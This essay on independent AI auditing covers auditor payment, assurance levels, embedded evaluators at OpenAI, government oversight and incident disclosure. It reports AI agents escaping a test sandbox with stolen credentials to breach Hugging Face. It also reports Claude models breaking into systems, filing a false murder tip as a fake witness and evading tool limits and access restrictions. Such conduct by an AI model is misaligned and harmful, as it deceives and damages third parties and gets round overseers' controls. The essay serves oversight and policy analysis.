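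Who pays the checker also seems to matter in richer countries with stricter regulators. Duflo and colleagues cite research on companies whose credit was rated by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed most when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

### How much of this applies to AI?

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in other industries or countries, but an AI scan reader is fairly similar to the Gujarat plants. A second team could check its answers by running the same version of the software on the same scans, which is easier than re-measuring a chimney whose emissions vary from week to week. A regulator can also take the product off the market.

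Paying evaluators for accuracy and assigning them at random would work less well for general-purpose AI models. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model is unlikely to sabotage its developer's safety checks. A second evaluator might disagree simply because it used different methods, and no available measurement would show which is right. Without an agreed right answer, it is hard to pay for accuracy. Random assignment would also work badly because there are so few evaluators and they have different specialities, so a draw would often pick one with the wrong expertise.

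The changes to how auditors are chosen and paid are therefore the easiest parts of the reform to copy. But nobody knows which parts produced the result in Gujarat, so a scheme that copies only these might achieve much less.

### Taking the payment out of the company's hands

Financial auditing, the model for much of AI assurance, never solved this problem. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to oversee the auditors of listed companies and limited the other services that auditors could sell to their clients. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, also wanted companies to change their auditors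 regularly, but Congress did not require this, and companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

Brundage and colleagues propose similar protections for AI. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties to AI companies. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a favourable auditor. People moving between AI companies and audit firms would have to wait before starting the new job. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors, but do not recommend a particular one.

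Koivula and Tlaie would go further and have leading AI companies pay into a common fund, run by an independent non-profit, that would select and pay the assessors. If each company contributed 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, the largest would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million. They estimate that this is in the same range as the audit fees of the biggest American listed companies. The fund would also rotate assessors so that none became too close to one company.

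Their inspiration is TÜV, the German safety inspectorate. After a boiler explosion at a brewery killed someone in 1865, more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. Insurance is useful here because an inspector who has to pay for accidents has a strong reason to find defects. Koivula and Tlaie doubt that this would transfer easily to AI, since one failure could affect many insured companies at once.

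Another proposal, in Garcia and Siegel Singh's *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), is for Congress to create a clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors, collect fees from AI companies and decide which auditor examines which company. They prefer this to audits by a government agency because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have made agencies less independent and less expert. As in Gujarat, the audited company would neither choose nor directly pay its auditor. But factories in Gujarat had to accept the auditor they were given, while AI companies would opt in to the fees. A company that expected a bad result could stay out, unless customers or insurers treated its absence as a warning.

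Somebody would also have to check the auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit body, modelled on the board that oversees financial auditors, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The government would give final approval to its standards. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* recommends public registers of assurers, regular competence tests, channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and published disciplinary decisions. These measures would mostly catch auditors whom somebody already suspects. Gujarat had penalties for dishonest auditors long before the experiment, but they achieved little until somebody started repeating the auditors' measurements.

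### Four levels of assurance

An auditor whom nobody can bribe or dismiss may still see only what the company chooses to show. Brundage and colleagues therefore use four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to grade how much confidence an audit's conclusions justify. The level describes the audit rather than the company, so a thorough audit could earn the highest level and still find that the company is dangerous.

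- AAL-1 is a time-limited audit, mainly of particular AI systems. The auditors see some non-public information but rely heavily on what the company tells them. This is the best of current practice, and the paper recommends it as a starting point for all frontier developers, meaning those whose models are no more than about a year behind the best.
- AAL-2 covers the company more as a whole. Auditors get more internal information and take less on the company's word. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
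- AAL-3 would take still fewer of the company's statements for granted and examine its systems, internal processes and risks more fully. It is not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally.
- AAL-4 would be continuous, and auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. This is not feasible yet either.

For example, suppose a developer says that it never lets a certain dangerous model use the internet. At AAL-1, auditors might read a description of the controls and test them on one system. At AAL-2, they might also inspect the records and interview the engineers. At AAL-3, they would want to confirm for themselves that the records were complete. At AAL-4, they would need to be able to detect forged records or a hidden copy of the model, which nobody can yet do reliably.

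The kinds of access the paper lists include a model's internal workings, its training process, the company's use of computing power, governance records and staff interviews. Auditors would get more of these at higher levels. For the most sensitive material, the company could give access to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement, or have an AI system summarise documents it won't hand over. A weakness of the second method is that the auditors would have to trust the summary.

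Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that evaluate AI models and would gain from a rule requiring audits. Still, their case for deeper access has become stronger. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside evaluators had usually received only the finished model, shortly before its release, and that the events behind this attack happened much earlier. Tests of the finished model also don't show what it does inside the company beforehand or whether the company's monitoring works. Apollo is an evaluator asking for more access, but the timing of these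 events strongly supports its argument.

### An honest test of the wrong thing

Even with full access, an evaluator may measure something that buyers don't need. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, observe that AI companies' own testers are mostly adult technical professionals, who look for the failures they can imagine. A security researcher may recognise a message as manipulation when a child would take it for ordinary conversation. This supports using testers with different backgrounds as much as using outside testers, because an independent team with the same background would have the same blind spot.

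A related problem arises when AI companies compete on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Companies may learn to do well on a benchmark without making their systems more useful. One remedy is for the evaluator to keep the tasks secret. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to compare public benchmarks with secret ones.

The simulation covers 40 months and contains six AI developers, an evaluator, a news organisation, a regulator, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers. Each developer's product has six abilities: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and working as an agent. Every month the developers divide their budgets among research, safety and product work. In some runs AI language models make the organisations' decisions, and in others fixed rules do. The customers follow rules in every run.

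Every benchmark gives the six abilities different weights. The developers never see the exact weights, but they can estimate them by comparing their scores with what they expected. On average, the benchmarks give more weight to reasoning and coding than customers do and, in the later months, less weight to safety. Dave and colleagues built in this mismatch because they think real benchmarks have it. They measured the gap between a product's published score and how well it met the needs of the customers for whom the benchmark was most relevant.

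Secret benchmarks narrowed the gap in most cases and widened it in a few, depending on which abilities they gave the most weight. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a product scores 90 for coding and 60 for safety, and a hospital weights coding at 30% and safety at 70%, so the product is worth 69 to the hospital. On a public benchmark that weights the two equally, the product scores 75, which is 6 points too high. On a secret benchmark that weights coding at 70% and safety at 30%, it scores 81, which is 12 points too high. A secret benchmark with the hospital's own weights would give the correct score of 69.

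The simulation has only one evaluator, and the researchers did not vary its independence, so it offers no evidence on who should choose or pay evaluators. They present it as a way to generate ideas, not a forecast. The size of the gap also depends partly on the mismatch they built in. But the hospital example shows that their point about weights holds without a simulation. Keeping a test secret stops companies from preparing for it, but the evaluator still has to test the right things.

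### The dismissals at OpenAI

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate independently. METR published a detailed report in late August 2026. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. Anthropic had already made a similar pledge. About three weeks later OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who were all members of its safety staff. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

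OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It did not connect the dismissals with METR, and it has not disclosed the specific violations. It also denies abandoning its promise on safety, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

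The three researchers dispute this. Korbak says that OpenAI told him in person, but not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replies that talking to METR was his job. Wang says that the company blamed her for having access to an executive's email. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three researchers' joint letter to OpenAI's safety committees, says that she had been given this access for recruitment, had asked IT to remove it, and had reported it within minutes when she accidentally opened a sensitive message. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents, and believes that OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. All three deny leaking a story about OpenAI's models to the press.

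Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because OpenAI has published no evidence and the researchers' version rests mainly on their own word. The reason Wang says OpenAI gave her did not mention METR. But according to NPR, all three allege that the stated reasons were pretexts, and that OpenAI was punishing them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. Wang warned that others who work closely with outside safety groups could be next. The episode matters for independence under either version, because an evaluator inside a company learns a great deal from staff who know where the problems are, and the company can dismiss those staff. If employees don't know which conversations led to their three colleagues' dismissals, they may avoid such conversations altogether. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

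### Evaluators inside the company

In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and includes protocols on conflicts of interest and waiting periods. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, explained its terms in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

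Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI provides the computing power, equipment and office space. For six weeks from early December, its staff can examine a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, as well as some of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce controls its report's conclusions, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI hasn't released. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the foundation that oversees the company, will receive the full version of the report.

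Transluce says that this is not "employee-like" access. Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) agree. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such arrangements, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

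Apollo has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts the team, the team must involve the company before the conversation becomes substantive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a further condition that bars Apollo from publishing what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. This protects OpenAI from rumours but also gives it some control over the employees' testimony.

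Evaluators did win one important concession, the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of their work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency". Transluce will likewise report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. Readers can then at least see where the gaps are, as they can with the UK AI Security Institute's list of conditions for its hacking test.

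Mowshowitz thinks people should welcome the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but also say that it falls short of Altman's promise. He is more doubtful about Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and OpenAI had reportedly considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but to Mowshowitz it looks more like contract work than an independent assessment.

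### Can governments insist?

The British government tests more frontier models than most governments, but its AI Security Institute depends on the goodwill of AI companies for access. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) explains that only new legislation could change this. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked the leading laboratories to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and the institute regained access after 17 days. So a checker that belongs to one government and takes no money from the companies can still lose access when another government objects.

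The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models in its 2024 election manifesto. Once in government, ministers put off the bill. According to press reports in 2025, they feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies and wanted to stay close to the Trump administration, which opposed strict regulation. Companies have also shown the institute unreleased models voluntarily, and might provide only the minimum under a legal duty. The leading developers are mostly American, so Britain's main sanction would be to keep a model off the British market. These are reasonable concerns, but the events of September show what can go wrong when oversight relies on companies' goodwill.

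The United States has also chosen a voluntary approach. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, sets up a classified process to measure how good AI models are at hacking. If a model passes a secret threshold, the government can ask its developer for access up to 30 days before the model goes to selected "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Liu objects in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the director of the National Security Agency both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes.

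Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards. Their contracts restrict outside work, so AI companies don't fund them. But several get much of their income from the Defense Department, which includes the National Security Agency. Those centres would be more independent of the AI companies than of the officials whose judgement they were checking.

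Members of Congress have proposed stronger oversight powers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three proposals, none of which had become law by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could arrange evaluations and block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, so a company could no longer decide alone what an evaluator sees. Most of that draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

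The European Union is the only one of the three with binding rules in force. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them by standardised methods. An accompanying code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply, also requires independent outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the company has made a reasonable effort to find a qualified evaluator and failed. The company still chooses and pays the evaluator, as in Gujarat before the reform. But the Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand the access they need, powers that the British institute lacks.

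### Objections to outside checking

Cost is probably the weakest objection to audits for the largest companies, if an audit costs them roughly the $10 million to $50 million that Koivula and Tlaie suggest. Time is a bigger problem, because Apollo's assessment of OpenAI takes four months and a developer may release a new model before it ends. Brundage and colleagues propose examining slow-changing things, such as a company's safety culture, thoroughly but only occasionally, and reviewing models whenever the company makes a major change. This is sensible, but it assumes that auditors can tell a major change from a minor one, as the FAA was supposed to do with the 737 MAX.

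AI companies also worry that anyone who can see a model's inner workings might leak or steal them. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under strict contracts. This is a good reply to the worry about theft, but the same confidentiality rules can also hide a fault, and a reader can't easily tell whether a missing paragraph contained a trade secret or bad news.

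Few people have the skills to do this work, and many of them have worked for an AI company or may want to. Koivula and Tlaie point out that former employees may hold shares they cannot yet sell. Audit firms could pool their specialists, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, and the British institute has recruited well despite paying less than the companies. A shortage still gives companies an excuse, and the EU's exception for those that cannot find an evaluator shows that the drafters expected a shortage. If every frontier developer had to be audited now, many of the audits would probably be bad.

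A checker can be captured, meaning that it starts to serve the company it checks, even if the company doesn't pay it. An organisation like Transluce needs access that only the company can grant. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but have not settled the details. An evaluator in this position has a reason to avoid offending the company, much as an auditor in Gujarat had a reason to protect next year's fee. There is no sign that Transluce has softened its findings, and its promise to disclose refused requests makes it harder to do so unnoticed. A legal right of access would remove the problem more completely than any rule about payment.

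Bad audits may also be worse than none if they make people less careful. In Gujarat the regulator knew that the reports were unreliable and ignored them. A hospital buying software built on a general-purpose model would not know whether to trust the audit. Assurance levels would help if suppliers had to state them, along with who chose the auditor and what the auditor could not see. Without those details, "independently audited" could describe either the unreliable audits in the Gujarat experiment or the more reliable ones.

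## How much of the evidence must be public?

A hospital can learn who chose an auditor, and what the auditor could not see, only if somebody publishes those details. But there are reasons not to publish all the evidence. Most buyers cannot use most of it, some of it would help attackers, and people write less frankly when they know the public will read the result.

### Four kinds of transparency

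People use the word "transparency" for several practices, and a company can follow one while neglecting the others. For a supplier of scan readers, they might look like this:

| Kind | What the supplier discloses | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | How it chose the test scans, who decided the right answers, and the pass mark | Other testers, who can repeat or criticise the test |
| Results | How many cancers the software found and missed on each type of scanner | Hospitals and insurers comparing products |
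| Incidents | A software update that caused missed tumours at three hospitals | Regulators, other hospitals with the software, and rivals who may have the same fault |
| Confidential access | Complaint files, training data and the software itself, under a promise of secrecy | Experts with enough time and skill |

Few patients could use this evidence directly, so they depend on a doctor, regulator or journalist to interpret it. The best audience is often whoever can act on the information. Supervisors published a result for each of the 19 American banks, so investors could compare them. INPO showed its scores for nuclear plants only to the industry, whose executives could fix the plants.

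Preparing to give outside experts confidential access can expose errors before the experts start. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some records. The company noticed the missing records in August while gathering material for METR, the outside evaluator, and found in them a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records and found no others as serious.

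### The case for publication

Publishing evidence lets people the company did not choose look for mistakes. The insurers' institute could check Waymo's crash rates because the data were public. Anthropic has published the record of one of its hacking incidents so that other researchers can build on its analysis. They can examine how the model reasoned in that case, though Anthropic chose which record to release.

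Publication also makes it harder to report only the good results, if it covers every test. In 2008 the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's records on 12 antidepressants with what had appeared in medical journals. The FDA had records of 74 trials and judged 38 of them positive. Journals had published 37 of those 38. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and three were reported as not positive. A doctor who read the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the FDA's figure was 51%. Reading the published papers more carefully would not have revealed the 22 unpublished trials.

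A supplier of scan-reading software could mislead a hospital in the same way. Suppose it tests its software at five hospitals, and the software finds 95%, 93%, 90%, 82% and 75% of the tumours. The average is 87%, but if the supplier publishes only the best three results, it can truthfully report 93%. The remedy is to announce each test publicly before running it, as American law has required for most later-stage drug trials since 2007, so that others can see when a result is missing.

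A published incident can also warn other companies. Anthropic ran its July search after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test connected to the internet, a mistake any company with an outside partner could make.

Several organisations collect such incidents in public databases, which are more useful for finding cases than for counting them. For example, the OECD entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), which has an AI-written summary, records break-ins at three organisations, but Anthropic disclosed a fourth about a week after the entry's date.

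### The case against relying on it

Companies often cite trade secrets as a reason to withhold evidence. This is a better reason for withholding software or training data than for withholding results, since a supplier of tumour-detection software can report how many tumours the software missed without revealing how it works. Test scans are a harder case because suppliers could tune their products to published scans, but an evaluator can release old scans once it has replaced them.

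Security is sometimes a stronger reason to withhold evidence. When Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that Claude had misused real websites, it left out some details and did not name the organisations that ran the sites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) explains that the organisations had asked for this and that the details could expose weaknesses in their systems. That is reasonable, but it prevents readers from checking how serious each case was.

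Readers may also misunderstand published incident data. In June 2022 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) published reports of 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems, and 273 of the cars were Teslas. But Teslas automatically send crash data to the company, so Tesla learns of crashes that other manufacturers may miss. NHTSA warned that it had not adjusted the counts for the number of cars or the miles they drove. A company with 50 incidents in 100 million uses has a lower incident rate than one with five in a million, even though its total is ten times higher.

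Even a careful news agency can misreport a disclosure. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), an AFP story, lists the White House among the organisations that Claude's actions affected. This was probably a misreading, because Anthropic had declined to name any of those organisations and had mentioned the White House as one it had briefed.

The last objection is that publicity changes what people write and do. INPO and NASA collected franker information by keeping it confidential. The clearest evidence of harm comes from heart surgery. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for individual surgeons and hospitals, adjusted for how ill the patients were. David Dranove and colleagues found in 2003 that the figures had led surgeons to avoid sicker patients, whose health suffered as a result. Defenders of the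 policy reply that deaths after bypass surgery in New York fell by about 40% in the first few years. An AI company that expects bad publicity from every incident could similarly protect its figures by searching its records less thoroughly.

### O'Neill's argument

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her BBC Reith Lectures, excerpted as *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), that more openness does not necessarily help people place their trust better. She wanted people to place trust "with good judgement" rather than simply to trust more, an aim close to calibrated confidence.

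She starts by claiming that deception damages trust but secrecy alone does not. People trust doctors and relatives who keep a lot private. Publishing more information exposes a lie only if somebody can check it, and large numbers of unsorted documents make checking harder. Publication may even encourage dishonesty, because people who know that their words will become public "may massage the truth", as when headteachers write bland references.

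O'Neill concludes that people need information they can trace to a particular source, check and assess for themselves. Where the subject is too technical for that, professionals should account for their work to people with enough time and experience to judge the evidence and report on it. The NHS panel members received more paperwork than they could take in, and little they could assess. They might have learned more from a one-page table of missed tumours, the chance to run the software on their own old scans, and a conversation with a hospital that already used it.

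Her evidence is weaker than her reasoning. She observes that trust seems to have fallen as openness grew, but she also argues that polls are poor evidence of any fall, since people who say they distrust the water companies still drink tap water. She can reply that she is judging the reformers by their own standard, because they believed that trust was falling and that openness would restore it.

A more serious objection is that information can protect people who never read it. Very few patients could have compared the FDA's files with the medical journals, but all of them benefit if one psychiatrist does. The information only has to be usable by somebody who is willing to check it and free to speak. O'Neill partly allows for this in her lectures by giving expert judges an important role. But the public then has to trust the judges, and she accepts that nobody has a complete answer to the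 question of who guards the guardians.

### How do people respond to disclosure?

Openness seems to make people trust AI companies more, at least in experiments. In *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025) asked people to judge company descriptions that varied in transparency, benevolence, adherence to outside standards, reliability and data quality. Clear explanations of the technology and a willingness to seek and use public feedback raised trust the most. Following national or international standards also raised trust. Reliability and data quality mattered less, because participants assumed the technology worked well enough for their limited use of it.

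This suggests that a company could gain more trust by explaining itself well than by making its product more reliable, so the trust may not be deserved. Hospital buyers might respond differently because they have more reason than the public to ask whether a product works.

Companies may fear that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments on this question with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw either a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the figure was uncertain and could be higher or lower. On a seven-point scale, average trust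 in the number was 4.5 among people who saw only the estimate, 4.3 among those who also saw the range and 3.5 among those who also saw the sentence.

When the researchers combined their four online experiments, stating uncertainty as a numerical range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and had no measurable effect on trust in its source. Stating it in words lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in its source by 0.21. So a supplier that writes "90% of tumours, with a range of 87% to 93%" should lose much less trust than one that writes "about 90%, though this is uncertain".

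The fifth experiment tested 1,531 readers of a real article about unemployment on the BBC News website in October 2019. Those who saw that the rate was between 3.7% and 4.1% thought the figure slightly less certain than those who saw only 3.9%, but trusted it and the statisticians about as much. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) reports similar results for Covid-19 figures from a survey of 10,519 people in several countries, in which a range slightly lowered trust in the number but not in its source.

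In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues showed some people a range half as wide as the original and others a range twice as wide. Less reassuringly, the width made no clear difference to how uncertain people thought the figure was, and very little to how much they trusted it. Perhaps they had no way of telling whether a range was wide. But calibrated confidence requires people to trust a scan reader that finds between 88% and 92% of tumours more than one that finds between 70% and 100%. A supplier could help by spelling out the worst case, for example that the second product might miss three tumours in ten.

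All these figures came from official or scientific sources with nothing to sell. People might react with more suspicion, or more respect, when a company admits it is unsure whether its own product is safe.

### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

Cruise, a driverless taxi company that General Motors controlled, received permission in August 2023 to charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a human driver hit a woman crossing a street there, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

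Cruise's staff met state and federal regulators the next day. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. Cruise's representatives planned to play a video without explaining it. In some meetings a poor internet connection interrupted the video, and nobody mentioned the dragging. Cruise also left the dragging out of its written report to NHTSA. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that the staff had set out to mislead them.

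The consequences took 14 months to unfold:

- On 24 October 2023 California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It said that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise, which insisted that it had shown the whole video, stopped its driverless service nationwide two days later.
- By the end of the year Cruise had recalled 950 cars to correct the software, its chief executive had resigned, and it had dismissed nine other executives and cut about a quarter of its staff.
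- In June 2024 the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses taxi services, imposed a penalty of $112,500 for withholding information.
- That September Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for its incomplete reports.
- In November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine under a deal that let it avoid trial.
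- In December GM stopped funding the taxi service. Cruise had resumed some driving with humans at the wheel, but never brought its driverless taxis back.

All three financial penalties were for what Cruise had told the authorities, not for the collision. They totaled about $2.1 million, a tiny amount compared with the more than $10 billion GM had spent on the company. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more. Waymo kept its permits and continued to expand in San Francisco, so regulators evidently could punish one company without stopping the whole industry.

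### Claude and the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a site where the public can send police information about unsolved killings. Claude presented itself as someone who might know about one of the killings. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators.

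Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, told the police on 7 October and published its report on 9 October. The report describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, getting round restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on one of its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it found had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less serious than the earlier break-ins. It attributed most of them to Claude's persistence in working around obstacles when it should have stopped. The company turned off internet access for all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring caught such behaviour. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions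 on US government websites* (2026) says the disclosure prompted a White House directive to AI companies to secure their systems.

The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable, The Straits Times reports, and said that their own safeguards had limited the harm. That is a good answer to the claim of minimal impact. The impact was small, but Anthropic was also lucky that the spam filter, which it did not control, kept detectives from spending time on an invented witness.

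Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and another nine to tell the police. The 72 days reflect poor monitoring, and nobody has produced evidence that the company was hiding anything. The nine days are harder to assess. They may be a reasonable time to investigate an incident that has done no harm, but the police could have checked their records much sooner if Anthropic had called them on the first day.

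### The price of concealment and delay

The Cruise and Anthropic cases are too different to show that Cruise collapsed because it concealed something and that Anthropic survived because it did not. A Cruise car had seriously injured somebody, while Claude had sent a tip that no detective read. Cruise also needed permits that California could suspend, and Anthropic needed no comparable permit to run its tests. It is not obvious which regulator would have punished Anthropic if it had kept quiet about the tip.

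GM might also have made the same decision without the scandal. It said that expanding the service would take too much time and money in an increasingly competitive market. The suspension surely added to these problems by keeping Cruise's driverless taxis off the road while Waymo grew, but nobody can say how long GM would otherwise have kept funding Cruise. Two months is too short to judge how much Anthropic's disclosure has hurt or helped it.

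These cases also cannot show that concealment usually fails. People know about Cruise because regulators found out. Companies that successfully hid an accident do not appear in the record, so a list of known cover-ups will always make concealment look riskier than it is. The Cruise case does show that a company can turn a crash that another driver started into a criminal case by leaving out one fact. It also shows that regulators need a way to discover the omission, since California's motor vehicle department said it learned of the dragging from another agency.

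The usual reporting rules would have done little to shorten the delay in the Philadelphia case. In 2023 NHTSA required companies to report serious driverless crashes within one day of learning about them. A similar rule would have shortened Anthropic's delay by at most eight days. It would not have affected the other 72, because the deadline would have applied only once the company found the tip. Such a rule can also give companies a reason not to look for incidents. A regulator could therefore also require companies to search their records at set intervals and to publish how much they searched alongside the number of incidents they found.

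## What can a shared test facility deliver?

Published results are hard to compare when every company designs its own test. A supplier whose software finds 95% of tumours may have tested it on easier scans than a rival whose software finds 90%. A shared test facility is a site, laboratory, dataset or service that many companies use to test their systems under the same conditions. Governments are paying for several, partly to make results comparable and partly because small companies cannot afford their own.

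### What companies share

| Kind of facility | What companies share | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Physical test site | A farm, hospital ward or mock factory | Problems with light, weather, dirt and machinery |
| Measurement institute | Definitions, reference samples and ways of stating uncertainty | Making results from different laboratories comparable |
| Common benchmark | A set of tasks and a scoring rule | Comparing many software products cheaply |
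| Supervised trial | A regulator's time, and sometimes limited permission to use the product | Finding out what evidence the regulator will want |

Regulators often call a supervised trial a sandbox. Britain's medical device regulator has run one called the AI Airlock since 2024. An early product in the programme was a Philips tool that drafts the summary of a radiology report. Taking part does not give a product regulatory approval. The regulator uses the trials to work out what it should require of such products, and the companies learn this early enough to collect the evidence.

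### An inspection robot at a test site

Suppose a company with 12 employees makes a robot that films pipes in power stations and marks patches of corrosion. It takes the robot to a physical test site. (All the numbers here are invented.)

The company and the site's engineers first agree on the claim to be tested. "Detects corrosion reliably" is too vague to test, so they settle on "version 3.2 of the software finds at least 90% of corrosion patches wider than two centimetres on painted steel pipes". They write this down before testing so that the company can't change two centimetres to three if the results are poor.

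Next the engineers choose the test conditions. Power station operators tell them that the pipes are often wet and that leaking steam sometimes hides them. The engineers build a run of pipe with 400 patches of corrosion and measure each patch with a calibrated instrument, because they need those measurements to tell whether the robot is right. They keep the positions of the patches secret from the company.

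The robot then passes each patch once.

| Condition | Patches | Found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 200 | 196 | 98% |
| Wet | 150 | 138 | 92% |
| Steam | 50 | 34 | 68% |
| All | 400 | 368 | 92% |

The engineers must also state how uncertain the 92% is. Chance accounts for about 2.7 percentage points either way. A second laboratory would also use slightly different lamps, paint and steam, and suppose experience shows that this adds 4 points. Independent uncertainties combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

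√(2.7² + 4²) ≈ 4.8

The result is therefore 92%, give or take about 5 percentage points. The robot scored above 90% in this test, but that does not establish that it would do so in another laboratory.

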